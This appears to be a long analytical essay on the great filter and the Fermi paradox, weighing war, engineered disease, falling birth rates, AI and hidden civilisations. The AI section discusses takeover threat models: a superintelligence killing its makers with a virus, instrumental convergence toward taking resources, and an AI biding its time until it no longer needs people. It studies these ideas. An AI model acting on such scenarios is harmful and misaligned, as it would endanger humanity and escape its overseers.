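Nuclear war could come early enough to stop a civilisation from spreading. Humans built the bomb before they put anything into orbit, and Hanson notes that a war would probably have to happen before a species had dispersed across its solar system, unless its weapons could destroy its sun. But such a war probably wouldn't kill everyone. Shortly before writing *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman asked Luke Oman about the risk of extinction. Oman had helped model a nuclear winter, in which smoke from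 a war blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. For a scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, he estimated that the chance of no humans surviving was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He expected places such as New Zealand to suffer less than the northern continents.

Even at the higher of those figures, a species that fought a thousand such wars, and recovered after each, would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all. Bostrom has in mind wars fought with much larger stockpiles than today's, which might do more damage. But in a radio essay, *In the Great Silence there is Great Hope* (2007), he allows that we might eventually recover from a nuclear war, an environmental disaster or a "deadly superbug".

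Ecological collapse has a similar weakness, because a late filter has to be very nearly inevitable. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) treats human strain on the Earth as an acute threat, but describes the risks as "not necessarily inevitable". Past collapses were also local. Rahvar and Rouhani count the Maya and Easter Island among the societies that never recovered, and China, Greece, Egypt and Iran among those that did. They worry that the world is now so connected that the whole planet could collapse. That would leave no neighbours to carry on, as there were in earlier cases, but the collapse would still have to be so severe that, in Hanson's words, "nothing was left to rise from the ashes". He adds that it would have to come before a species could free itself from its biology, for instance by becoming machine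 intelligence.

If the whole filter lies ahead of us, the past steps must have been easy, and another tool-using species could evolve after the first went extinct. The Earth should stay fit for complex life for roughly another billion years, and our ancestors took only about 25 million years to get from the split between apes and monkeys to spaceflight. A successor might well discover the same technology and die of it too, but the filter would then have to work repeatedly on the same planet.

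### Engineered pathogens

Engineered diseases come closer to meeting Bostrom's conditions. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, considers pandemics a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a reason to expect the same threat on other planets. Evolution requires organisms to pass on instructions for building the next generation. No copying process is perfect, so every evolved species will have something like genetic disease. An intelligent species will want to cure it, and in learning how, will also learn how to cause such diseases.

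Sotos expects this to happen before a species settles other worlds, because settlement is much harder and most individuals care more about staying healthy than about moving away. By then, medicine will have produced a large, dense and mobile population on a single planet, which is ideal for an epidemic.

His model has two parameters. E is the number of people or groups with the means to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, the probability that the civilisation is still there after y years is

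C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

and its median lifetime is approximately 0.7 / (E × P). For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To get an idea of E for biotechnology, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million authors, about 180,000 of whom had written at least five papers. Far fewer people could make a dangerous organism today, but a few new methods might quickly put that within reach of many of these authors.

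Suppose a million people in each civilisation could destroy it, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so. The median lifetime of a civilisation is then about 700 years. Half of the remaining civilisations disappear every 700 years, so after 80 of these periods, or 56,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ is left. That is as strong as the great filter needs to be, and 56,000 years is much less than the time it takes to cross the galaxy.

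Sotos argues that to defend itself, a civilisation would have to detect each attack, find a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease took hold. If biology allows a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts a million years.

The timing is a bigger problem for the model. With a median lifetime of 700 years, about 82 per cent of civilisations would survive the first 200 years. Ivliev estimates that a species like ours could have self-extending industry in space by then. For only one in 10²⁴ to last that long, the median would have to be two and a half years. If 180,000 people had the means, each would need about a 1 in 650,000 chance per year of ending civilisation. That is not absurd for one planet, and Sotos suspects that human nature may rule out a chance as low as one in a billion. But the risk would have to be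 that high almost everywhere. If even one civilisation in a thousand kept the technology under very tight control, roughly one in a thousand would survive.

Sotos also counts a civilisation as dead once it can no longer communicate between the stars. An attack that wrecked its infrastructure might be enough, even if most people survived. The model doesn't allow for recovery after the first such event, so its figures describe how long civilisations keep transmitting, which is what he needs for the Drake equation. The great filter requires that nobody ever rebuilds, but a disease that spared a few isolated communities would leave people who could do so.

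### Physics experiments

An experiment that destroyed the planet would leave no survivors and no successor species. Turchin and Yampolskiy take an example from Bostrom's later work, in which a particle collider creates a strangelet, a form of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself until it has consumed the Earth. Physicists might have excellent reasons to run the experiment, and they would not survive to learn from the mistake. The timing is also plausible, since humans have built large colliders but have not yet settled beyond Earth.

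However, nobody has evidence that any physics experiment would destroy a civilisation. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years at higher energies than any collider can reach, without destroying it. A fatal experiment would have to create conditions that nature does not, and practically every species would have to try it before spreading beyond its home planet. Turchin and Yampolskiy reject a related proposal, that a probe sent into the Earth's core could release its gases catastrophically, because a late filter has to work whatever the planet, the biology or the politics. An unknown physics disaster avoids that objection only because nobody has specified what the disaster would be.

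### Falling birth rates

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes falling birth rates as a filter that involves no catastrophe. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size. Dougan fits a curve to this decline and expects the figure to settle near 1.35. He also considers an extreme case in which it falls to 0.6.

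| Long-run births per woman | Ten million people left | Ten thousand left | One left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 2549 | 3002 | 3607 |
| 0.6 | 2273 | 2434 | 2647 |

Dougan thinks birth rates would also fall in other intelligent species. They would be at the top of their food chain and so have few young to begin with. Medicine would keep those young alive, contraception would let parents choose how many to have, and a comfortable life would give them other things to do.

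Even in the extreme case, the population would take four centuries to fall to ten thousand, at least twice as long as Ivliev thinks humans need to establish industry in space. Dougan argues more convincingly that a shrinking and ageing society might lose the workers and inventors it needs for interstellar travel long before it died out.

Low birth rates are also unlikely to kill everyone. Hanson argues that groups which spread come to outnumber the others, and the same applies to groups that have large families. Suppose that in a population of ten billion, one person in a thousand belongs to a group that averages three children per woman in every generation, while everyone else averages 1.35. After about nine generations each group has some 200 million people, and the total soon starts to rise. Dougan calls a rebound possible but sees no evidence for one, and he points out that no advanced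 economy has reversed its decline. But those are national averages over a few decades, and a small growing group might not show up in them. The main uncertainty is whether children in such groups would keep having large families for centuries.

Dougan must also explain why machines would not carry on without their makers. He suggests that they never become conscious and that they stop working when their last maker dies, and he offers the absence of machines in the sky as evidence. This argument is circular, because the empty sky is what he set out to explain. Spreading does not require consciousness either; Hanson remarks that crabgrass colonises without having a purpose.

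### How much of the filter disasters could explain

Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even that would account for only six of the roughly 21 powers of ten in the filter. Such disasters could explain much more only if they followed very reliably from situations like ours, and he saw no good reason to expect that.

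A defender of the late filter can reply that disasters need not account for the whole filter, since a strong early filter would leave fewer civilisations for them to stop. This is reasonable, but it puts most of the filter in the past. If the early steps were easy, disasters must have stopped almost every one of an enormous number of civilisations, and nobody has shown that war, disease, ecological damage or low birth rates could do that so consistently.

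### Does caution help?

Hanson hoped that if the filter is ahead of us, knowing this might at least improve our chances. He suggested taking more care with ecosystems and physics experiments, and building sealed refuges in which some people could survive a great disaster. Shulman questions this hope with a story from decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to meet him. If almost all civilisations like ours fail, then almost all of their plans for survival fail too. Our adopting a plan is therefore strong evidence that it won't work. Knowing about the great filter doesn't help, because other civilisations could look at an empty sky and draw the same conclusion.

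Shulman is not a complete fatalist. He accepts that a plan might improve our chances, even if we would still almost certainly fail, and that it might even work well if a bizarre fluke had made it available to us and hardly anyone else. James Miller and D. Felton, whose 2017 paper Turchin and Yampolskiy quote at length, conclude that we should be wary of easy and obvious precautions, because others have probably tried them. They recommend looking for knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had, such as facts about the universe that only became observable as it aged.

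Turchin and Yampolskiy go further and propose choosing at random, for example by letting a quantum device decide which technologies to give up. They suggest about seven random yes-or-no choices if a hundred civilisations have already failed, which gives 128 possible paths and at best about a one per cent chance of finding a safe one. The chance cannot be much higher, because if the method saved one civilisation in ten, about ten of the hundred would have survived and the sky would not look empty. A civilisation that chooses at random may also give up the technology that would have saved it. They describe the method as a last resort, and it would require more global coordination than humans have.

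In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, a reply to Bostrom and Hanson, Wei Dai suggests that we think of ourselves as choosing a policy for every civilisation in our position. Such civilisations are more common in universes where the filter is late, so a policy of working hard against late filters would help more of them than it would burden. Hanson answered that a late filter may look better from a God's-eye view but is still discouraging news for people who already know that they exist. Dai's argument also assumes that the effort sometimes succeeds, which Shulman doubts.

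A simpler reply is that nobody knows the filter is late. If it is early, there may have been no earlier civilisations whose failures could be evidence that our plans will fail, and war and engineered disease are ordinary risks that precautions can reduce, though Bostrom warns that being alone would not make us safe. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the filter is late and nearly perfect, but thinks that if that is wrong, caution would raise our chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent. Caution still adds about one percentage point to our overall chance, almost all of it from the possibility that the filter is behind us.

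## The view that a technology able to replace its makers would itself spread

Artificial intelligence seems to fit Bostrom's description of a late filter better than nuclear weapons or engineered diseases do. Any species with computers has good reasons to make them more capable, and a species that lost control of a very capable machine might not get a second chance. Some researchers have therefore proposed that AI is the great filter. The usual objection is that a machine able to take a planet from its inhabitants could also leave it, so if AI regularly destroyed its makers, the galaxy should be full of machines.

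### The case for AI as the filter

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) argues that AI advances much faster than the ability to settle other planets. AI improves as quickly as computing power and data allow, and it may soon improve itself. Settling other planets takes energy, new materials and ways of keeping people alive in hostile places, all of which develop more slowly. Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or even centuries. If other species develop these technologies in the same order, each goes through a period in which it has very powerful AI but only one planet.

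Garrett describes two ways for a species to die during that period. Before superintelligence exists, rival groups may put AI in charge of weapons, and its fast decisions may escalate a conflict beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into nuclear war. A superintelligence would no longer need its makers, and their demand for energy and space might get in its way. It could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because biological parts are slow, fragile and hard to maintain. He also expects regulation to lag behind the technology and some countries to bend the rules. Settling several planets would help, since people on the others could survive a disaster on one and learn from it.

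He then works out what this means for the Drake equation. He takes the three astronomical factors together to be about 0.1 per year, and adopts an optimistic 0.1 for the combined fractions of planets that produce life, intelligence and technology. A new civilisation then appears in the galaxy about once a century, and the number transmitting at any time is

N ≈ 0.01 × L

where L is how many years each one lasts. If AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years, N is only 1 or 2, which is consistent with the failure of radio searches to find anything.

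But those searches would probably have failed even if civilisations lasted much longer. With a lifetime of a hundred million years, the same formula would give a million civilisations, or about one for every 100,000 stars. A search of 1,000 stars would still have about a 99% chance of finding none. Garrett's estimate of short lifetimes therefore comes from his view of AI, and radio silence does little to confirm it. Some biologists put the fractions for life and intelligence many powers of ten lower. If they are right, there would be nobody to hear however long civilisations last.

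Garrett's expectation that AI will come before settlement looks more likely to be right in late 2026 than when he published it. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, while nobody lives permanently beyond Earth. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) thinks AI that matches human abilities may exist before the end of the decade, whereas Ivliev puts self-extending industry in space 50 to 200 years away. The gap between the two is harder to predict than their order, because AI is likely to be a key tool for getting people to other planets, as Garrett points out. We also can't infer from the order whether powerful AI is fatal.

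In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) singles out AI by ruling out other threats. Bailey teaches at the US National Intelligence University and was writing for intelligence officers. He cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, or at most 1.4 per cent over two centuries. He thinks climate change is slow enough for a species to respond, and that nuclear weapons are limited by the rare expertise needed to build them and by states' fear of using them. That leaves technologies that spread easily and that people do not fully understand, of which he considers AI the most worrying.

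Bailey expects conflict with AI for two reasons. The first is that advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species on Earth, and the Neanderthals died out when they shared the planet with modern humans. The second rests on two theses from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not share human values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same means to them, such as survival, better technology and resources, and humans would be competing for the same resources.

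His argument by elimination is weaker than his account of AI. He dismisses an early filter because it would make the Earth exceptional, and he thinks we should assume the Earth is typical. He overlooks the selection effect that makes our existence weak evidence about the early steps.

### Why the machines would count as an expanding civilisation

Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to take its makers' resources, but it also gives the AI much the same reason to take the asteroids and other stars. Bailey himself suggests that the filter may be the AI offspring of some other species, now "moving through the cosmos" and destroying any biological competitors that reveal themselves. Such machines would be a very successful expanding civilisation. Since Bailey expects them to want resources, it is hard to see why they would have left the solar system alone until a species in it revealed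 itself.

Garrett's argument has a similar problem. He writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilisation as further evidence of a filter, but he says little about what would stop the machines. By his figures, about 50 million technical civilisations have arisen in the galaxy in the past five billion years. If AI destroyed them all, something must also have stopped the machines from spreading in all 50 million cases.

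The general objection has five premises:

1. An AI that replaces its makers has at least their technology, and probably soon has better.
2. Machines with that technology can travel between the stars.
3. Among many such AIs, at least a few would have some use for matter and energy beyond their home planet.
4. Machines that keep settling new star systems are an expanding civilisation.
5. We see no sign of an expanding civilisation.

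It follows that AI has replaced its makers on very few planets in our past light cone, perhaps none. Any explanation for the absence of aliens must also explain why we don't see their machines.

The fourth premise is a matter of definition. The "expanding lasting life" in Hanson's account can be machines, and it makes no difference to astronomers whether the colonists are biological. The fifth is weaker if the machines travel at almost the speed of light, since astronomers would then have little warning of their approach. The same reasoning applies to any disaster that spreads. If a physics experiment started a reaction that consumed star after star at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, astronomers could see the damage from far away. An accident that destroyed only one planet would be much harder to notice and is therefore a better candidate for the filter.

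This objection is older than either paper. Gregory Lewis made it in a 2012 blog post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, which he also published on his own site as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). An unfriendly AI, or UFAI, is one whose goals are bad for humans. Lewis took the idea from Hanson's parenthetical remark that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". He also credited the researcher Katja Grace with a more thorough discussion about two years earlier.

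Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the dangers of AI at the Singularity Institute, commented on the post that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the problem of the great filter. As far as he could recall, nobody at the institute had ever thought otherwise. Another commenter argued that anyone who blames AI must then explain why no robotic civilisation ever colonises the galaxy. At the time, the participants could name hardly anyone who seriously believed that AI was the explanation.

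An AI that replaced its makers and spread would make the empty sky harder to explain. Suppose one in ten species at our stage would settle the stars, and another six in ten would lose their planet to an AI that settled the stars instead. Seven in ten would then lead to an expansion, so the rest of the filter would have to be seven times as strong as without AI to keep the sky as empty as it is.

If the objection is right, either very few species reach our stage or something stops nearly all of them before they build an AI that can replace them. If such an AI is only years or decades away, a late filter has to act before then, unless it also stops machines, as an insurmountable barrier to interstellar travel would. A disaster that always struck just before AI would also be a strange coincidence, because different species would presumably invent things in different orders. Rapid progress in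 AI is therefore some reason to think that the filter is early, as long as machines can travel between the stars.

### What the empty sky says about the danger from AI

None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis gives an example in which a planet has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would be empty because nobody else existed to build a superintelligence, but we would still probably not survive its arrival.

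The empty sky is evidence against believing both that many species reach our stage and that AI often replaces them and spreads. Suppose a thousand other species reached our stage long enough ago for us to see the results, and each had a one in ten chance of being replaced by an AI that expanded. The probability that this happened to none of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁵, so we can practically rule out this combination.

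How much that should reassure us depends on what we thought about the filter beforehand. Suppose someone gives even odds that AI is dangerous in this sense, wherever the filter lies. They also assume that if the filter is late and AI is not dangerous, something else keeps the sky empty. Once they rule out a late filter with dangerous AI, their estimates change as follows.

| Initial probability that the filter is early | Revised probability that the filter is early | Revised probability that AI is dangerous |
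|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |

Someone who already thought we were probably alone learns almost nothing about AI. A person who was confident of a late filter should become much less worried about AI, but only because they expect something else to stop us first. As another commenter on Lewis's post put it, a late filter would mean that we face some unidentified risk much more likely than an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence.

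The late filter would not have to be large to make visible spread from Earth unlikely. *Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010) starts from the observation that none of the more than 10²⁰ stars we can see has produced a visible interstellar civilisation. If even a tenth of the filter, counted in powers of ten, is still ahead of us, our chance of starting a wave of colonisation is below one per cent. That limit applies to any wave that begins on Earth, including one started by an AI that destroys us and then spreads visibly. Katja Grace argues in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that the main rules for reasoning from our own existence all favour larger late filters, which would make this kind of AI catastrophe less likely and other kinds of failure more likely.

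*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that, unless we are unique, something must limit the growth of civilisations like ours before they get very much larger. It concludes that there is no good reason to worry about indifferent machines consuming ever more resources, but plenty of reason to worry about the great filter. This reassurance about machines depends on our not being unique. If the filter is early, we may well be unique, at least within the region we can see, and then there are no other civilisations from whose fate we could learn about machines.

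### When two warnings are better than one

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller (2018) assumes that we face at most one of two dangers, unfriendly AI or a late great filter. We might still find convincing evidence for both. His Bayesian models suggest that we should then possibly be more optimistic than if we had convincing evidence for only one.

A small example shows how this could happen. Imagine 1,000 civilisations, of which 20 per cent will die from AI, 20 per cent from a late filter, and 60 per cent face neither danger. In 900 of them, the forecasters are reliable and warn of a danger only when it is real. In the other 100, the forecasters in effect toss a coin for each danger. The proportions of real dangers are the same in both groups.

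| Warnings given | Civilisations with reliable forecasters | Civilisations with useless forecasters | Share that will die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither danger | 540 | 25 | 2% |
| AI only | 180 | 25 | 93% |
| Late filter only | 180 | 25 | 93% |
| Both dangers | 0 | 25 | 40% |

A civilisation that hears only the warning about AI should be very worried, because its forecasters are probably reliable. If it hears both warnings, it knows the forecasters are useless, because they have told it something impossible. Its best estimate is then 40 per cent, the same as if it had no forecasters.

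The comfort depends entirely on the assumption that the same people or methods produce both warnings. Suppose instead that two separate teams study the two dangers, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of giving a warning if its danger is real and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. The chance of dying is then 75 per cent after a warning about AI alone and 86 per cent after warnings about both. People who worry about AI and people who worry about a late filter often rely on similar reasoning about unprecedented technology, so their mistakes may well be related, but nobody has measured how closely, which justifies Miller's "possibly".

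### Machines that would destroy their makers and go no further

AI could still be a late filter if it killed its makers and then failed to spread. This might happen in several ways, but it would have to happen almost every time. If one in a million of the AIs in Garrett's 50 million civilisations spread, there would have been about 50 expansions in our galaxy alone.

Garrett's war scenario may not involve a capable AI at all. Automated weapons could turn a crisis into a nuclear war long before any machine could look after itself, and the war would leave no successor to colonise anything. But a nuclear war is no deadlier when software starts it than when a general does, so Luke Oman's low estimate of the risk of extinction still applies. AI might make such wars more frequent, but survivors could still rebuild. A more serious possibility is that AI might help amateurs design diseases, which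 would increase the number of people in Sotos's model who could end civilisation. AI would then only strengthen an existing candidate for the filter.

An AI might also kill everyone and then stop working when the power failed. Today's systems depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. If an AI killed everyone with a virus it had designed but couldn't replace its own parts, it would leave a planet with neither people nor working machines. If it also destroyed the biosphere, no other intelligent species could evolve there later, so very little could spread from there.

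This would be the usual outcome only if machines could kill their makers well before they could do without them, and did so in that interval. An AI capable of planning a takeover would presumably realise that it still needed people and would wait. The disaster is easier to imagine as an accident, or as the work of malicious people helped by an AI, than as a deliberate takeover. Garrett finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence would need biological support at all, so this scenario can't explain what happens to the machines that worry him most.

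Makers and machines might instead destroy each other. Garrett's conclusion refers to calamities that end both the biological and the "postbiological" civilisation, and a war between them could do that. But machines should be harder to exterminate than people. They need no air or crops, and a copy could survive in a bunker or on the Moon for as long as its hardware lasted. With the right equipment, one surviving copy could start again. To explain the empty sky, war would have to destroy every such copy on nearly every planet where it was fought. It seems more likely that war would sometimes leave one side in control.

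One exception is an AI with limited goals, which could end a civilisation without ever leaving the solar system. In the discussion of Lewis's post, one commenter imagines an AI told to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It wires their brains for constant pleasure, finds a way to blow up the Sun, and then shuts itself down because its task is complete.

Others replied that the machine might not stop there. If it aimed to be as certain as possible of success, it could with little effort send out probes to collect more resources and check that the Sun had gone. A limited goal therefore keeps an AI in its own system only if the AI stops when the job is probably done, rather than continuing to reduce the chance of failure. Designers could deliberately build AIs that stop. But if AIs with bad goals were common, their goals would presumably vary, and the galaxy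 would stay empty only if practically none of them ever had a goal that required more than its own system could provide.

Some authors expect all advanced machines to have little interest in expansion. In a 2026 article that Ivliev discusses, Popov traces the human urge to expand to a desire for prestige, which rational machines would lack. Ivliev agrees about human motives but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. A machine that wanted to preserve knowledge or protect itself against disaster would have good reason to send probes or archives to other stars, though it might do so quietly. *The Dark Planet* adds that a superintelligence might hide from older and more powerful rivals, or might find the physical universe intolerably slow and turn inwards. These motives are plausible for some machines but are unlikely to apply to all of them.

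Garrett has himself moved towards an explanation in which the machines survive. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, he proposes a "transcendence filter", in which civilisations soon replace the technologies that we know how to detect. Suppose a technology becomes a million times better between when others could first detect it and when something undetectable replaces it. That takes about twenty doublings, so if technology doubles in power every 25 years, others can detect the civilisation for about 500 years. That period falls to about a century if the doubling time is five years, and to about twenty years if it is one year, which Garrett thinks possible for machines that improve themselves. He points out that our own radio traffic has shifted from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions of weak mobile devices in less than fifty years.

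This explains radio silence better than extinction does, since it does not require every civilisation to die, but it is a worse explanation of why nobody has settled the solar system. If long-lived machines are common and their abilities double every year, they have had ample time to get here, and changing how they communicate would not hide what they did to asteroids and stars. Garrett recommends that astronomers look for the waste heat of very large structures, which would remain detectable long after their builders had stopped using radio.

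## The view that advanced civilisations stay home or spread unseen

Garrett's transcendence filter is one of several theories in which civilisations survive for a very long time and we fail to notice them. In some, they stay at home, which would still be a late filter, but a harmless one. In others, they have spread but hide, sleep or use very little energy. The last stage on Hanson's list would then have already happened, and the filter could be much smaller than the empty sky suggests.

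### Restraint and sustainable growth

In March 1982, *Physics Today* printed letters raising concerns about Tipler's self-replicating probes. According to a summary in the newsletter Science Frontiers, some of the writers doubted that an intelligent species would be stupid enough to build machines that consume energy and materials and might come to treat their makers as competitors. Radiation in space could also alter a probe's program and so change its behaviour.

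In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman used this danger to explain the silence. As Ivliev summarises their argument, uncontrolled probes could become an infection of the galaxy, so advanced civilisations may choose not to build them. The fear is reasonable, because a probe whose numbers keep doubling needs only about 37 doublings to outnumber the galaxy's hundred billion stars, and its makers might learn of a fault too late to do anything about it.

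Ivliev replies that this is a reason to control probes rather than stay at home. A civilisation could send probes that cannot copy themselves, or that make two or three copies and shut down if they fail an inspection. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, adds that fear can be a reason to send probes, since a civilisation afraid of its neighbours needs to know where they are. Restraint also gives a civilisation little protection against another civilisation's probes. To stop those, it would need machines around a great many stars, so it would have to spread anyway.

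Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, question Hart's comparison with the way humans settled the Earth. Exponential growth in human populations has often, perhaps always, been unsustainable, and some societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, do not grow exponentially. Civilisations elsewhere may also grow slowly, or grow fast and collapse. On this view, the empty sky shows only that fast growth doesn't last. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) commends the theory for challenging a presumption drawn from a single species.

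A civilisation spreading between the stars can't keep growing exponentially for long. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year is about ten trillion times larger after 3,000 years. Even ships travelling at the speed of light could reach fewer than a billion stars in that time. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that such a civilisation may collapse because it grows faster than it can spread.

However, filling the galaxy doesn't require fast growth. Spread over ten billion years, the same 37 doublings could take 270 million years each, a growth rate of about a quarter of one per cent per million years. No obvious shortage would prevent growth that slow. So the theory works only if civilisations practically stop growing and never start again, or if a collapse reaches every colony. Haqq-Misra and Baum allow for the second case, in which a "graveyard civilization" once filled the galaxy and nobody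 has found its ruins.

### Transcension

John Smart thinks that civilisations keep growing, but inwards. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that advanced intelligence moves into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing, until it ends up in something like a black hole. He expects black holes to be ideal computers and sources of energy. Because clocks run slowly near them, they would also offer a kind of one-way time travel, and a civilisation could wait there for others to arrive and merge with it. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, he imagines these civilisations comparing what each has learned on its own.

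This would also explain why nobody sends messages. A message that the recipients couldn't answer in time would make them more like the sender, so they would have less new to contribute when the two civilisations met. Smart suggests that advanced civilisations might therefore have an ethical rule against contact.

Smart bases his view that nearly every civilisation goes this way on an analogy with embryos. Identical twins differ in many details, but they develop the same organs in the same order. He thinks the universe has a few equally reliable processes, and that civilisations which remain in ordinary space are "developmental failures", which should be very rare. The analogy is weak. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection weeded out the ones that didn't, over many generations. Smart speculates that black holes may produce new universes, which might allow something similar, but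 nobody has evidence that they do.

Ivliev's more practical objection is that a single accident could destroy a civilisation that keeps everything in one place, so even one that uses nearly all its resources for inward computing has a reason to keep a few backups elsewhere. He thinks transcension may describe where most of the resources go without ruling out probes.

The theory predicts that radio leakage from any young civilisation will reliably stop as it approaches transcension. It also predicts that planets with signs of life will be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, where the oldest civilisations would already have transcended. Astronomers can't check this second prediction yet because they have no map of living planets.

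### The zoo hypothesis

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball suggested that extraterrestrials know about us but leave us alone, much as people leave animals alone in a nature reserve. They may be waiting until we reach some technical or moral standard. The obvious objection is that one dissenting group could break the ban. Defenders answer that the oldest civilisation in the galaxy might be a hundred million years ahead of the next, in which case it could impose the ban on all later ones and leave machines to enforce it. This is more plausible than many species independently agreeing on the same policy.

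The keepers would also have to hide their own works. A civilisation that could police the galaxy would presumably use a lot of energy, yet the stars around us look natural. Either the keepers use almost none of that energy, or they show us a fake sky, as the planetarium hypothesis proposes. Other galaxies look natural too, even though the light we see from a galaxy a hundred million light years away left it long before there were humans to hide from. To explain this, the rule would have to protect any planet that might one day produce astronomers.

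If advanced civilisations hid from us perfectly, as the zoo hypothesis allows, the galaxy would look empty to us. Haqq-Misra and Baum think it may be impossible to test this hypothesis until humans begin exploring other stars.

In most of De Visscher's simulations in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), artificial intelligence dominates the galaxy. He expects it to regard unrelated biological life as neither a threat nor a resource, and so to ignore us or perhaps study us. Indifference explains why nobody has attacked or greeted us, but it explains the natural appearance of the sky less well than the zoo hypothesis does. Machines that did not care about us would lack a zookeeper's reason to leave our asteroids alone.

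### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that civilisations have already taken over large regions of space and are sleeping until the universe cools. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

The reason is the cost of computing. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2

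of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. The coldest thing available everywhere is the background radiation left over from the early universe. It is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and as the universe expands it will fall to around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years. The same energy will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. With that multiplier, the Earth's mass, converted to energy, would pay for more computing than the whole observable universe could pay for today. Computers can avoid most erasure by running their steps reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors.

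If most of what a civilisation values, such as knowledge or happy minds, depends on computing, it should therefore save its energy. Early arrivals would spread, secure their territory and go dormant. They would leave guards to stop latecomers from using up the resources, for instance by banning large-scale colonisation with self-replicating probes. This helps with the problem of dissenters, because the dormant civilisations have resources to protect and therefore a motive to enforce the ban.

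Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue that a civilisation able to turn any matter into energy would have little reason to put out the stars. A star radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime, so the civilisation would lose very little by letting it burn. If it could get energy only by fusion, the stars would be burning the fuel it needed, and we should see it doing something about that.

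Other losses are large enough to be worth preventing, such as the matter that colliding galaxies fling into intergalactic space. Steering one galaxy clear of another would take about 3.5 per cent of its mass, and over a billion years the engines would shine as brightly as 500 trillion Suns. Astronomers see no such light. Any sleepers nearby must therefore place little value on the matter lost in collisions, or on gathering more from beyond their own region.

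The physics of the main argument is wrong, according to Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Charles Bennett is a physicist who helped to found the theory of reversible computing. He and his co-authors point out that erasing a bit doesn't destroy disorder but moves it somewhere else. The formula above gives the price of moving it into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of things that are not yet as disordered as they could be, such as hot bodies next to cold ones. An engine running between two such bodies can erase bits and leave the disorder in the colder one. The number of bits it can erase before the two reach the same temperature is

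N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the present entropy, or disorder, of the two bodies together and S_max is the most they can hold with the energy they have. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so there is nothing to gain by waiting for it to fall.

Waiting benefits a civilisation only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. Bennett and colleagues find that until then, the cooling sky is an extra reason to expand, because an insulated box of today's background radiation will later be useful as a source of heat. Stars that shine freely into space waste temperature differences that a patient civilisation would want to save, so a universe full of waiting civilisations should show signs that they are managing its stars.

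Both sides use simplified models, and Bennett and colleagues concede that the details of an expanding universe might make the dispute irrelevant. Still, they have removed the reason for thinking that most advanced civilisations would wait. Some might wait for other reasons, but the same could be said of almost any behaviour.

### Would rational machines bother to expand?

The astrophysicist Popov's view that rational machines would lack the human urge to expand also applies to civilisations that control their machines. According to Ivliev's account of the argument, which Popov published in May 2026, civilisations eventually become too complex for their members to run, so they share their largest decisions with AI. The AI would reject expansion for prestige or romance, and the civilisation would live on without such expansion.

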